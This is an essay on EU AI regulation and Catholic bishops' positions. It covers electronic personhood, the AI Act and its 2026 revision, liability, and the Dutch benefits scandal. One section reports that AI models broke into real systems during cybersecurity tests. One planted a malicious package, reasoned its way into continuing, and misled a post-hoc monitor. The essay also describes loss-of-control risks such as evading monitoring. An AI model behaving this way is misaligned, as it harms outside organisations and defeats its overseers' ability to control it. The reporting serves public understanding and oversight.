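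The ethics commission supported a separate directive on AI liability, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025. It asked whether a purely artificial system should enjoy copyright protection, but did not answer directly. It also warned that progress in generative AI and research into self-conscious machines had drawn attention to "existential risks", a term that usually refers to human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. It proposed a wider ethical debate that would include a possible international moratorium on some research into self-conscious machines. EU law contains no such moratorium, and the AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

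Pope Francis called for a binding international treaty on AI in his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024. This call appears in COMECE's press release but not in the statement itself. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI in May 2024.

The 2026 release reprinted by ICN mentions neither existential risks nor a treaty. Its call for European leadership in international cooperation is broad enough to cover new treaties or rules on the most dangerous systems, but taking part in conferences could also satisfy it. The bishops may be as worried as before and have had other reasons for the change. A treaty already existed by 2026, and the plenary assembly, whose members come from many countries, may have preferred broader wording than a small ethics commission. Catholic Culture quotes the statement's closing promise that the church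 "will continue to accompany" the Union, which leaves room for more specific requests later.

### "Electronic persons"

COMECE's most persistent request has been that the EU not give robots or AI systems legal personality, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. The dispute goes back to February 2017, when the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. It asked the Commission to consider several ways of compensating people harmed by robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a special legal status for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots. These robots would be "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for any damage they caused.

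COMECE objected in a submission that April and explained its reasons more fully in the 2019 paper. The working group wrote there that the Parliament had recommended the new status, but the Parliament had only asked for it to be considered.

COMECE starts from the claim that the human person is the foundation of every legal order. Human beings have legal personality, with its rights and duties, because they are human. A person is responsible for an act only if they were free to do otherwise, and this freedom is more than autonomy. A robot lawnmower is autonomous because it sets its route without help, but it cannot consider whether it ought to mow at all. COMECE concludes that the law cannot make a robot responsible and must instead identify the people who built, sold or used it.

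Two supporting arguments are weaker. The working group held that robot personality would conflict with Article 6 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone the right to recognition as a person before the law. But recognising robots would not withdraw recognition from any human being, just as recognising companies has not. COMECE also opposed treating robots like animals in liability law, on the grounds that this would move them towards the world of the living. But under most European rules on animals, the owner or keeper pays when a dog bites someone. This is the kind of human responsibility COMECE wants, so its objection is to the symbolism of the comparison.

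The EU has not adopted the idea of electronic personality. The Commission never proposed it, and the Parliament itself considered it unnecessary in an October 2020 resolution on civil liability. Neither the AI Act nor the new liability directive gives AI systems legal personality. The Act places duties on the people, companies and public bodies that make, sell or use AI systems, and under the directive victims claim against manufacturers and other businesses.

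COMECE wanted this outcome and has come close to claiming credit for it. Its news item on the expert group behind the 2019 ethics guidelines, *Will the EU face AI's ethical, legal and political challenges?*, says that in June 2019 the group opposed legal personality "as suggested by COMECE". This shows that the two agreed, but not that the experts took their position from the bishops. More than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics had also signed an open letter against the idea in 2018. *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the European Economic and Social Committee's opinion, says that the committee, which represents employers, trade unions and other groups, "continues to oppose" any form of legal personality for AI. By June 2020 COMECE considered the proposal "definitely discarded".

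### Pope Leo's address of 30 October 2026

Two weeks after COMECE adopted its statement, Leo XIV returned to the subject in an address to AI scientists and other guests of the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's advisory body on bioethics. The address was published in Italian as *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026). He said some people now propose rights or even legal personality for AI systems, and warned that this could obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed facing "a faceless entity", in the English version. He based the warning on paragraph 99 of *Magnifica humanitas*, where he writes that these systems have no body or experiences and feel no joy or pain.

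It was one of five points Leo made. He also said that the future of AI depends on human choices, including the choice to reject some applications, and that its benefits should reach those most in need. Decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, he said, must remain under effective human control. His example was a person whose name ends up on a list. *Report from the Vatican* (2026), by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, reproduces the English wording, "target list", which suggests war. The Italian refers to a list of suspects, which suggests policing. Marcus, who was in the audience, endorsed all five points.

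Leo's last point, which he considered perhaps the most urgent, was that many of the ethical principles are already known and the world now needs institutions that can apply them. He said it especially needs international ones, with common standards, independent oversight and remedies for harm. COMECE's 2020 paper, which covers supervisors and rules of evidence, is closer to what Leo described than the list of principles COMECE adopted in 2026.

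### The comparison with companies

Legal personality has never belonged only to human beings. A company can own a warehouse, sign contracts and lose a lawsuit, although it has no body or feelings. In 2017 New Zealand gave legal personality to the Whanganui River, with human representatives to act for it. On this view, legal personality is a tool that a legislature may use wherever it solves a problem. The American legal scholar Lawrence Solum considered whether an AI could act as a trustee in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992). He took the practical objections seriously but did not find all of them decisive.

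Treating AI systems as electronic persons would mainly help victims. If a delivery robot injured a cyclist, for example, the robot's manufacturer, the firm that trained its vision software, the map supplier and the service operator might each blame the others. If the robot were an electronic person with its own insurance, the cyclist could claim against it at once, and the four firms could argue later about who should bear the cost.

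COMECE answers that a company is a legal fiction with natural persons behind it. People invest in it, direct it and sometimes go to prison for what they do in its name. Most companies fit this description, but it is not clear that every company must. The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that, under some US company laws, people could set up a firm, hand its decisions to software and then withdraw, leaving a legal person with no human members. Others dispute his reading of those laws. Even if he is right, a legislator might see the result as a loophole to close.

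A more practical reply is that the cyclist needs money, and the robot has only what someone has given it. If her losses come to €300,000 and the robot's fund holds €50,000, she is €250,000 short. If the law makes the robot solely liable, the four firms don't have to pay the difference, so they have less reason to build a safer robot. Leo's warning about a faceless entity is strongest here. In 2017 Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant similarly warned in *Of, for, and by the people* that people could use artificial legal persons to shield themselves from liability.

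Supporters could require a larger fund and keep the firms liable for the rest. That would protect the cyclist, but so would compulsory insurance for the operator, without creating a new kind of legal person. Motor insurance already works like this in the EU. Electronic personality might still help when no operator can be found, for example if a software agent runs on rented servers and pays its bills from its own digital wallet. Even then, a court might only need the power to seize the wallet, as admiralty courts can seize a ship when its owner is abroad. On present evidence, COMECE has the stronger legal argument, though mainly for these practical reasons and less because of its theory of freedom.

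### Whether an AI could have interests of its own

Some philosophers ask whether future AI systems could be harmed in a way that matters morally. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or have robust agency in the near future, and that developers should begin to prepare. The basic argument is that if an animal's pain counts because of how it feels to the animal, an equal pain in a machine should count too, whatever the machine is made of.

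Leo replies that AI systems feel nothing. Many scientists agree with him about present systems, and a chatbot's description of its own sadness is poor evidence against him, because it has learned from human descriptions of sadness. But there is no accepted test for consciousness, and what is true of present systems may not be true of later ones. Another common reply is that talk of AI welfare diverts attention from people AI already harms. This is a fair concern about priorities, but it does not show that a machine could never suffer.

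The answer to this moral question does not decide the legal one. A company has legal personality although it has no feelings, and a pig cannot own property or answer for damage in court although the EU treaties recognise animals as sentient beings. If an AI system turned out to be capable of suffering, a parliament could forbid people to mistreat it without making it liable for anything. It could also create an electronic person to simplify insurance claims without supposing that the machine had an inner life. COMECE tends to treat the two questions as one when it uses human freedom and dignity to argue against electronic personhood, which the Parliament had raised as a way of paying for damage.

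Catholic teaching does not rule out moral concern for beings that are not persons. The Catechism, the church's official summary of its doctrine, condemns causing animals needless suffering, although it does not give them the dignity of human beings. COMECE's papers leave more room for doubt than the Pope's address. In 2019 COMECE wrote that robots were incapable of critical reflection and ethical decisions "at least in its present phase of development". Five years later its ethics commission described a self-conscious machine as a tangible possibility. The moratorium it wanted to discuss resembles one that the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed in 2021. Metzinger wanted a ban until 2050 on research that aims at or knowingly risks artificial consciousness, because the machines themselves might suffer.

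## The AI Act and its revision: human oversight, transparency and accountability

If an AI system cannot be a legal person, the law must specify who is responsible for it. The AI Act divides duties between a system's provider, which develops it or sells it under its own name, and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. These duties are the closest EU law comes to two of the bishops' principles: that human agency must remain paramount, and that responsibility, transparency and accountability must accompany AI. This comparison does not appear in COMECE's release.

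Many of the duties do not apply yet. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force and postponed them to December 2027. The bans, the rules on labelling AI content and the duties for general-purpose models already apply.

### A program that marks exams

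Suppose a company in Lyon develops a program that marks essays in university entrance exams, and a public examination board in another member state buys it. Software that evaluates learning outcomes is on the Act's high-risk list, so the company and the board will both have duties once the high-risk rules take effect.

From the design stage on, the company must look for risks to candidates' rights, reduce them and keep reviewing them. It must use relevant and sufficiently representative training data and check the data for bias. If almost all the sample essays came from native speakers, for instance, the program could mark down unusual but correct phrasing. The company must also keep technical documentation and automatic logs so that an inspector can later reconstruct what happened.

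Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while in use (the text and new dates are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*). The examiner in charge must be able to understand the program's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its marks correctly, reject or reverse a mark, and stop the program. The company must also help the examiner stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It could, for example, hide the program's mark until the examiner has entered their own.

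Article 13 then requires the company to give the board usable instructions covering the program's purpose and accuracy, the circumstances in which it may go wrong and the oversight it needs. If the program is unreliable on essays under 200 words, the board should learn this before the exam and can send those essays to an examiner. The company checks its own compliance, signs a declaration that the program complies and registers it in an EU database.

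From then on the board must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep the logs for at least six months and tell candidates that it is using the program. As a public body, it must also assess the program's effect on fundamental rights before using it. If it discovers a serious problem, it must alert the company and the national authority. The company must keep monitoring the program after the sale and correct or withdraw it if it breaks the rules.

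If the board instead buys an ordinary chatbot and decides by itself to mark exams with it, the board becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the Lyon company's duties. The Omnibus spells out the help the board can demand from the chatbot's maker, including information on known failures and access for testing. The maker owes no such help if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system.

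The Act largely meets the bishops' demand for responsibility, since it assigns every task to someone. Whether it secures human agency depends on how the exam board organises the work. An examiner who has to confirm 400 marks in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each essay and will seldom disagree with the program. The Act requires the board to support its overseers but sets no minimum time for a decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the job the policies give them. He also feared that a nominal overseer makes a bad system look acceptable and takes the blame for it. He proposed requiring public bodies to show in advance that oversight works for the system in question. Article 14 partly meets this proposal by requiring providers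 to design for *effective* oversight, but providers of exam software judge for themselves whether they have succeeded.

### What the public can find out

The instructions under Article 13 go to the board rather than the candidate. She will know that the board used the program, and in some cases she can demand an explanation of its role in the decision. Article 50, which has applied since August 2026, gives the public more direct information. Besides the duties on chatbots and deepfakes, it requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a form that other software can detect. Lewis Silkin (2026), a British law firm, warns its clients that this affects everyday material such as marketing copy and synthetic voiceovers.

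Systems that reached the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marks, while newer ones had to carry them from the start. The Slovenian regulator AKOS points out that the extra four months did not apply to other transparency duties, such as disclosing deepfakes.

A mark of this kind might be a pattern in the pixels of an image or a signed note in the file. People need software to detect it, and a screenshot can remove some kinds. The Act requires marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible, so a missing mark will never prove that a photograph is genuine. The visible label on a deepfake is more useful to an ordinary viewer, but the person who publishes the deepfake has to add it, so fraudulent deepfakes will not carry one.

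Organisations that publish AI-written text on matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. With this exception, lawmakers accepted accountability as a substitute for transparency. Newspaper readers may not learn that software drafted an article, but they know who is legally responsible if it is false.

### The bans on manipulation and exploitation

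Article 5 prohibits some AI practices. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists nine prohibitions, eight of which took effect in February 2025. The banned practices include manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, which the bishops' principle on discrimination, exclusion and manipulation also covers.

The legal definitions are narrow. To break the ban on manipulation, an AI system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban on exploiting vulnerability covers people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and has the same threshold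 of significant harm.

If the shopping assistant that plays on a customer's loneliness sells a subscription for €12 a month, the harm is probably too small for Article 5 to apply, and it is doubtful whether loneliness counts as a specific social situation. General consumer law may still forbid the practice. The bishops would presumably object whatever the price, because the assistant treats the customer's loneliness as a commercial opportunity. Legislators have a good reason to set a higher threshold, since Article 5 carries the Act's largest fines and advertisers need to know when it applies.

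Parliament and Council used the Omnibus to add the ninth ban, which the Commission had not proposed. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The lawmakers cite the victims' human dignity as one of their reasons. A provider breaks the law if it intends its system to produce such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. A user breaks the law only by deliberately using a system to make such material.

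### Fines and supervisors

A company that engages in a banned practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, including failures of human oversight and labelling, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent. Small and medium-sized companies pay at most the lower of the two figures.

For the second group of breaches, the Omnibus extends this concession to "small mid-caps", companies that are too large to count as small businesses but have fewer than 750 employees. For such a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine falls from €15 million to €3 million, which is 3 per cent of its turnover. The maximum fine for engaging in a banned practice remains €35 million.

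National authorities supervise most AI systems. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and the Omnibus extends its supervision to most systems that a company builds on its own model and to AI inside very large online platforms. The AI Office may therefore supervise a company's chatbot, while a national authority supervises a tutoring app that another firm builds on the same model. The Office can inspect premises, order the withdrawal of a system, and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate. It must publish its decisions on breaches and fines. The Omnibus requires the Commission to give the Office enough staff and money but doesn't specify an amount.

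### What the Omnibus changed

The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package on digital law. The Parliament and the Council accepted the delay it proposed but changed much of the rest.

| Subject | AI Act of 2024 | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as exams | From 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission finds that standards or other aids are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
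| High-risk systems in products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the same finding, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks from older systems | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
| Intimate images without consent, child abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
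| Staff knowledge of AI | Organisations must ensure a sufficient level | Governments and the Commission encourage it | Organisations must take measures to support it |
| Public registration of systems in high-risk fields that providers judge to be harmless | Required | Dropped | Required, with fewer details |

Members of the Parliament wanted fixed dates for predictability, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. They adopted their negotiating position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Fixed dates also ruled out the earlier start that the Commission's version would have allowed if the standards had arrived in time. The final text appeared on 24 July, at the very last minute according to *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, a note by the Spanish law firm Garrigues.

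### The case for delay

Supporters of the delay argued mainly that the technical standards were not ready. The Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, for example, and a standard would specify which tests the Lyon company should run and what it should record. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is also presumed to comply with the law. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the postponement partly to the wish to have standards and guidelines ready first.

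Governments and the Commission were late too. Lawmakers state in the Omnibus that the slow creation of national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that they were still a draft when the Omnibus appeared in July. A company could reasonably complain that it had to obey rules before it could find out whether they applied to its product.

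Cost was a further argument. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs for each of certain high-risk systems. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised saving from the whole digital package, which includes the AI rules, at €5 billion by 2029. Delay alone does not reduce the cost per system, but it may spare companies from paying for tests that a later standard makes useless.

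Business leaders linked these problems to competitiveness. In an open letter of July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's ability to compete. Some critics of the Act wanted more than a delay. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, no matter when its rules take effect.

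### The case against delay

In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities supported simplification in principle but worried about the effect on fundamental rights of postponing the core rules while AI was developing so fast. They asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. They also opposed dropping the public register, because providers would find it easier to declare a risky system harmless if nobody could see them do it. Lawmakers kept the register but did not keep the original date for those duties.

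Civil society groups were harsher. In November 2025, 127 organisations, including trade unions, called the wider package "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". Much of their criticism concerned data protection, but they also objected to weakening the AI Act before its main safeguards had come into use.

This objection is stronger than the 16-month delay alone suggests. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. The original Act contained a similar exemption, but the Omnibus moves the cut-off from August 2026 to December 2027. A company that has lawfully sold one copy by then may keep selling the same design afterwards. If the Lyon company launches its program in March 2027, a private university could use it for years without the company ever having to meet the high-risk requirements.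 Programs intended for public authorities, such as the examination board, must comply by August 2030 in any case.

Missing standards are a strong reason to delay the requirements for providers to measure accuracy or robustness, but a much weaker reason to delay the board's duties to choose a competent examiner, give that person the authority to disagree and tell candidates about the program. These duties require little engineering, and guidance was already available, such as the guideline on human oversight from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA. Lawmakers could have delayed the technical requirements and let the simpler duties begin in August 2026. They postponed both, including protections for human agency that did not depend on the standards.

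COMECE does not appear to have taken a public position on the Omnibus. The bishops almost certainly knew about it, since Michael McNamara, who helped steer it through the Parliament, was an announced speaker at their October assembly. Yet the press release that ICN reprinted does not mention the postponement, which had been law for almost three months. In June COMECE reported a speech by Emmanuel Agius, the moderator of its ethics commission, who said that technical regulation alone was not enough and that AI governance must rest on a robust understanding of human dignity. That view is compatible with either supporting or opposing the postponement.

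The bishops' call for Europe to act urgently fits poorly with a postponement, although they might reply that rules protect no one if they cannot be applied. Leo XIV came closer to the subject in his August address, though he did not mention the Omnibus either. Quoting paragraph 106 of *Magnifica humanitas*, he asked for robust legal frameworks, independent oversight and "a political system that does not abdicate its responsibility".

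### Compensation without the AI liability directive

Fines go to public budgets, so a person harmed by AI needs another route to compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive to make compensation claims easier. In its 2024 statement, COMECE praised the proposal as an important addition to the AI Act that would help consumers claim damages and strengthen their trust in AI. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, the German MEP responsible for the proposal in Parliament, opposed the withdrawal.

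The directive would have helped people who had to prove that someone was at fault. Suppose the examination board ignored the instruction to have an examiner check short essays, and a candidate lost her university place because of a wrong mark. She could have asked a court to order the board to disclose evidence about the program. If she showed that the board had breached its duty and that this had probably influenced the mark, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the wrong mark. The board could then have tried to prove otherwise.

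The new Product Liability Directive will not help her, because it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, not the loss of a university place. She can appeal against the mark, or claim under national liability law, where she generally has to prove fault and causation. Equality law may help if the program disadvantaged her because of her ethnic origin, and data protection law if the board processed her data unlawfully. She may also complain to the authority that enforces the AI Act, but it cannot award her compensation.

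The Omnibus further weakens her position, because she cannot cite the AI Act's duty of human oversight until the high-risk rules apply to the board's program. A claim based on fault is easier to make when the claimant can point to a specific legal duty that the other side has broken. EU law therefore offers the person harmed less accountability than COMECE hoped for in 2024, except where a defective product causes physical or material damage.

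### The most capable models and loss of control

Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. The AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

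The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale across the Union. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must assess and reduce the risks, test whether the model can be made to misbehave, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

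The Act's articles do not list loss of control among these risks, although the preamble mentions problems of control and models that copy themselves. The voluntary code of practice lists it and describes it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", with deception and resistance to goal changes among the possible sources. Signatories must examine this risk for every model in the systemic-risk class, even if they consider it remote.

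A developer that has signed the code of practice first describes how people could lose control of its model, then tests whether the model has abilities and tendencies that would make this possible, such as evading monitoring. It compares the results with limits it set in advance, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is too high, it has to add safeguards or hold back the release. It reports its reasoning to the AI Office. Developers choose their own limits, however. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta refused and has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's requirements.

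### When AI models entered real systems during tests

Events in 2026 showed the risk of letting a model work for hours without anyone monitoring it. In September, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One outside partner had built all the tests. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Individual runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

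In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 placed a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained to enter a security company's database. It had repeatedly written that it believed its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic restarted the model from several points in the record with clearer signs that the systems were real, it usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in favour of continuing and had been reckless in pursuing its task.

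Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. An internal research model stopped once it realised that the systems were real, though in most of Anthropic's reruns it carried on.

A right to override a system, like the one Article 14 gives the examiner, was of little use here because nobody knew there was anything to override. Anthropic found three of the incidents in July by searching about 141,000 records of earlier tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company began the search after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had accessed the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

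Relying on a model's account of itself also proved risky. Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures because the models had described the internet as a simulation. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. In a trial, a new automated monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block harmful actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Keeping people in charge of systems this capable means controlling what a model can access and stopping its actions in time, since its explanations may mislead people who read them afterwards.

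Isolation from the internet would have prevented these four incidents, but it is not a complete solution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further case in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions. In a simulation of the earlier Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80 per cent of runs and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so the 30 per cent figure may not predict their behaviour in real systems.

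The incidents were not a full loss of control. Anthropic found no sign that the models concealed their actions, worked with other AI agents or pursued goals beyond the exercise, and people could have cut the connection at any time if they had been watching. But a model did exceed limits that its users took for granted, which is a small-scale version of the failure to direct a model reliably that the code of practice describes.

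The law is less clear here than in the exam board's case. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, and legislators probably did not have an accidental connection in mind. Anthropic notified the organisations affected and agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate, with access to staff and records for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic chose METR and negotiated the terms with it, whereas Leo's call for independent oversight suggests an investigator that a company cannot choose.

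## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: discrimination and people treated as data

AI far simpler than Anthropic's models can do serious harm when officials use it in decisions about people's income. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents on childcare benefit as fraudsters, and it used a self-learning program to help choose whom to check. COMECE's release does not mention this case, but it tests two of the bishops' principles, that AI must not become a source of discrimination or exclusion and that people must not become data.

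The Dutch state introduced the benefit in 2005 to cover part of what working or studying parents pay for childcare. The poorest families get back up to 96 per cent of the cost and the richest about a third. A benefits office within the tax authority pays in advance and settles the final amount later, so parents often learn of a mistake only after they have spent the money.

### How the model scored claims

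The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reconstructed the process in an investigation completed in July 2020. The benefits office had used what it called a risk classification model since 2013. Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect claims and kept adding new ones. This produced a scorecard with a value for each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery.

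Each month the model used the scorecard to give every new or amended claim a score between 0 and 1. The more a claim resembled earlier incorrect ones, the higher it scored. The office passed the 100 highest-scoring claims to officials for a manual check and paid most of the others automatically.

The official who received a claim could see what the parent had entered, and her nationality, but not which indicators had produced the score. The official could phone her, ask for documents or invite her to the counter. The office could withhold her payment in the meantime, and it paid the arrears if she satisfied the official. The office's director said the aim was to catch errors early so that parents would not face large repayments later. That was sensible, but an official who knows only that a computer selected a claim has a reason to suspect the parent and cannot judge whether it is a good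 one.

### How nationality entered the process

One indicator was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality. Claimants without it scored higher, though never high enough for that reason alone. The model did not distinguish between other nationalities, and it counted dual nationals as Dutch. The regulator could document the indicator's use from March 2016 to October 2018, while the tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013.

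The office needed to know claimants' nationality because foreigners qualify for the benefit only if they live in the country legally, but the indicator did not measure legal residence. A German registered in Utrecht and a Ghanaian with a valid permit were both entitled to the benefit, yet the model rated both as riskier than a Dutch neighbour. The regulator concluded that the indicator was unnecessary and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) called the use of the model racial profiling. The government replied that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor, which is hard to accept because the model gave claimants a higher risk score if they were not Dutch citizens.

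Officials also used nationality outside the model. In 2014, after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they retrieved data on all 6,074 Ghanaian claimants. In such searches, a second nationality could also count against Dutch citizens.

In its penalty decision, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million. Of this, €750,000 was for storing Dutch citizens' second nationalities, €1 million for the indicator in the model and €1 million for using nationality to look for organised fraud. The minister accepted the findings. The regulator had asked about the matter in 2017, but the head of the tax authority wrongly answered that nationality played no part in selecting claimants for checks. The benefits office did not correct this answer until April 2019.

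In April 2022, the Dutch tax office received a second fine, of €3.7 million, for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters (DutchNews, 2022). The list contained 270,000 names, some of them children's. According to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022), an internal investigation found that managers had told staff to treat nationality and appearance as signs of possible fraud.

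### The harm done by strict rules and by officials

Most of the damage came after a check, when the office reclaimed the benefit for the entire year if a signature was missing or a parent had not paid her full share of the costs. This also happened to parents whom the model had never selected. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a 2020 report by a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, describes the practice.

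Suppose a year of childcare cost €20,000 and the state covered 96 per cent. The parent owed the nursery the remaining €800 but paid only €500. Because she was €300 short, the office demanded back the full €19,200 benefit. A well-paid parent who made the same mistake would have had to return about €6,700, because he had received less.

The law did not clearly require this. In 2009 the state's own lawyer advised the office to assess every case individually and called the strict reading merely arguable. The office chose the strict reading, and the highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. Parliament had also passed the benefits law without a hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. The government had argued that an office handling so many payments had to work like a machine. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired a second parliamentary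 inquiry, listed the missing clause among the political choices that laid the basis for the misery.

Between 2012 and 2019 the office also accused 25,000 to 35,000 people of intent or gross negligence. People with this label could not get a repayment plan suited to their income and had to repay the debt in 24 equal instalments, which in the example above means €800 a month. If they fell behind, the office could seize a car or force the sale of a home. The government later had a sample of the labels examined, and 94 per cent of those were unjustified by current standards. A 2016 memo proposed labelling everyone who owed more than €3,000, without any check, to deal with 7,000 requests for repayment plans. Amnesty International describes this as the office's practice, but the committee could not establish what happened to the proposal.

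When the tax authority suspected a childcare agency, it sometimes stopped the benefits of all the agency's clients before examining them one by one. Senior officials assumed that 80 per cent of such parents were at fault and 20 per cent honest, but had no figures to support this. The office was also under financial pressure because it received €25 million for extra checks and had to earn that sum back every year by reducing unjustified benefit payments. The tax authority told the regulator that it did not use the model to choose these group cases, although staff sometimes looked up the scores afterwards.

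At 100 claims a month from January 2013 to October 2018, the model can have sent officials roughly 7,000 claims at most. The state has since compensated about six times as many parents, so the model cannot have been the main cause of the scandal, and Amnesty International calls it a small but important part. The model made foreign parents more likely to enter a system in which a small mistake could ruin them.

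Parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer, so their cases were decided on files they could add nothing to. Officials and judges did more to cause this than software did. The bishops' principle against reducing people to data would have to cover the paper form and the repayment rule as well as the algorithm to address most of the injustice here.

### Resignation and compensation

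The government resigned in January 2021, a month after the committee reported. The state had already promised every wrongly accused parent at least €30,000. About 69,000 people applied, and the recovery office had assessed nearly all of them by the end of 2025. The government told the Dutch senate that about 60 per cent of recognised victims had received the minimum and the rest had received more (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The average payment was about €40,400 and the total was more than €1.7 billion, which implies that some 42,000 parents were paid. In March 2026 the responsible minister was still reporting to parliament on compensation for additional damage and on giving parents their files (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2026).

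The payments mainly compensate for wrongful accusations and repayments. In 2021, Amnesty International objected that the scheme offered no effective redress for the discrimination itself and asked for separate compensation for parents the model had selected partly because they were not Dutch.

### Whether today's law would have prevented it

Using nationality in this way was already illegal. The regulator based its fines on data protection law that applied at the time, but it took more than four years from the first tip-off to the penalty. The AI Act could have helped mainly by requiring the tax authority to look for the problem before using the model.

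The model would probably count as high-risk under the Act. That category includes any AI system that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare a decision, but never those that profile people, and the Dutch regulator found that this model did. The tax authority therefore probably couldn't avoid the classification by arguing that the model only chose which claims to check. The Act's preamble also excludes some administrative software of tax authorities from the high-risk category for law enforcement, but public benefits are a separate category. Because the tax authority ran the model as its own system, it would have the duties of both a provider and a deployer.

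Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use such a system. They must describe:

- how, how long and how often they will use it
- which groups it is likely to affect, and what harm those groups risk
- who will oversee it
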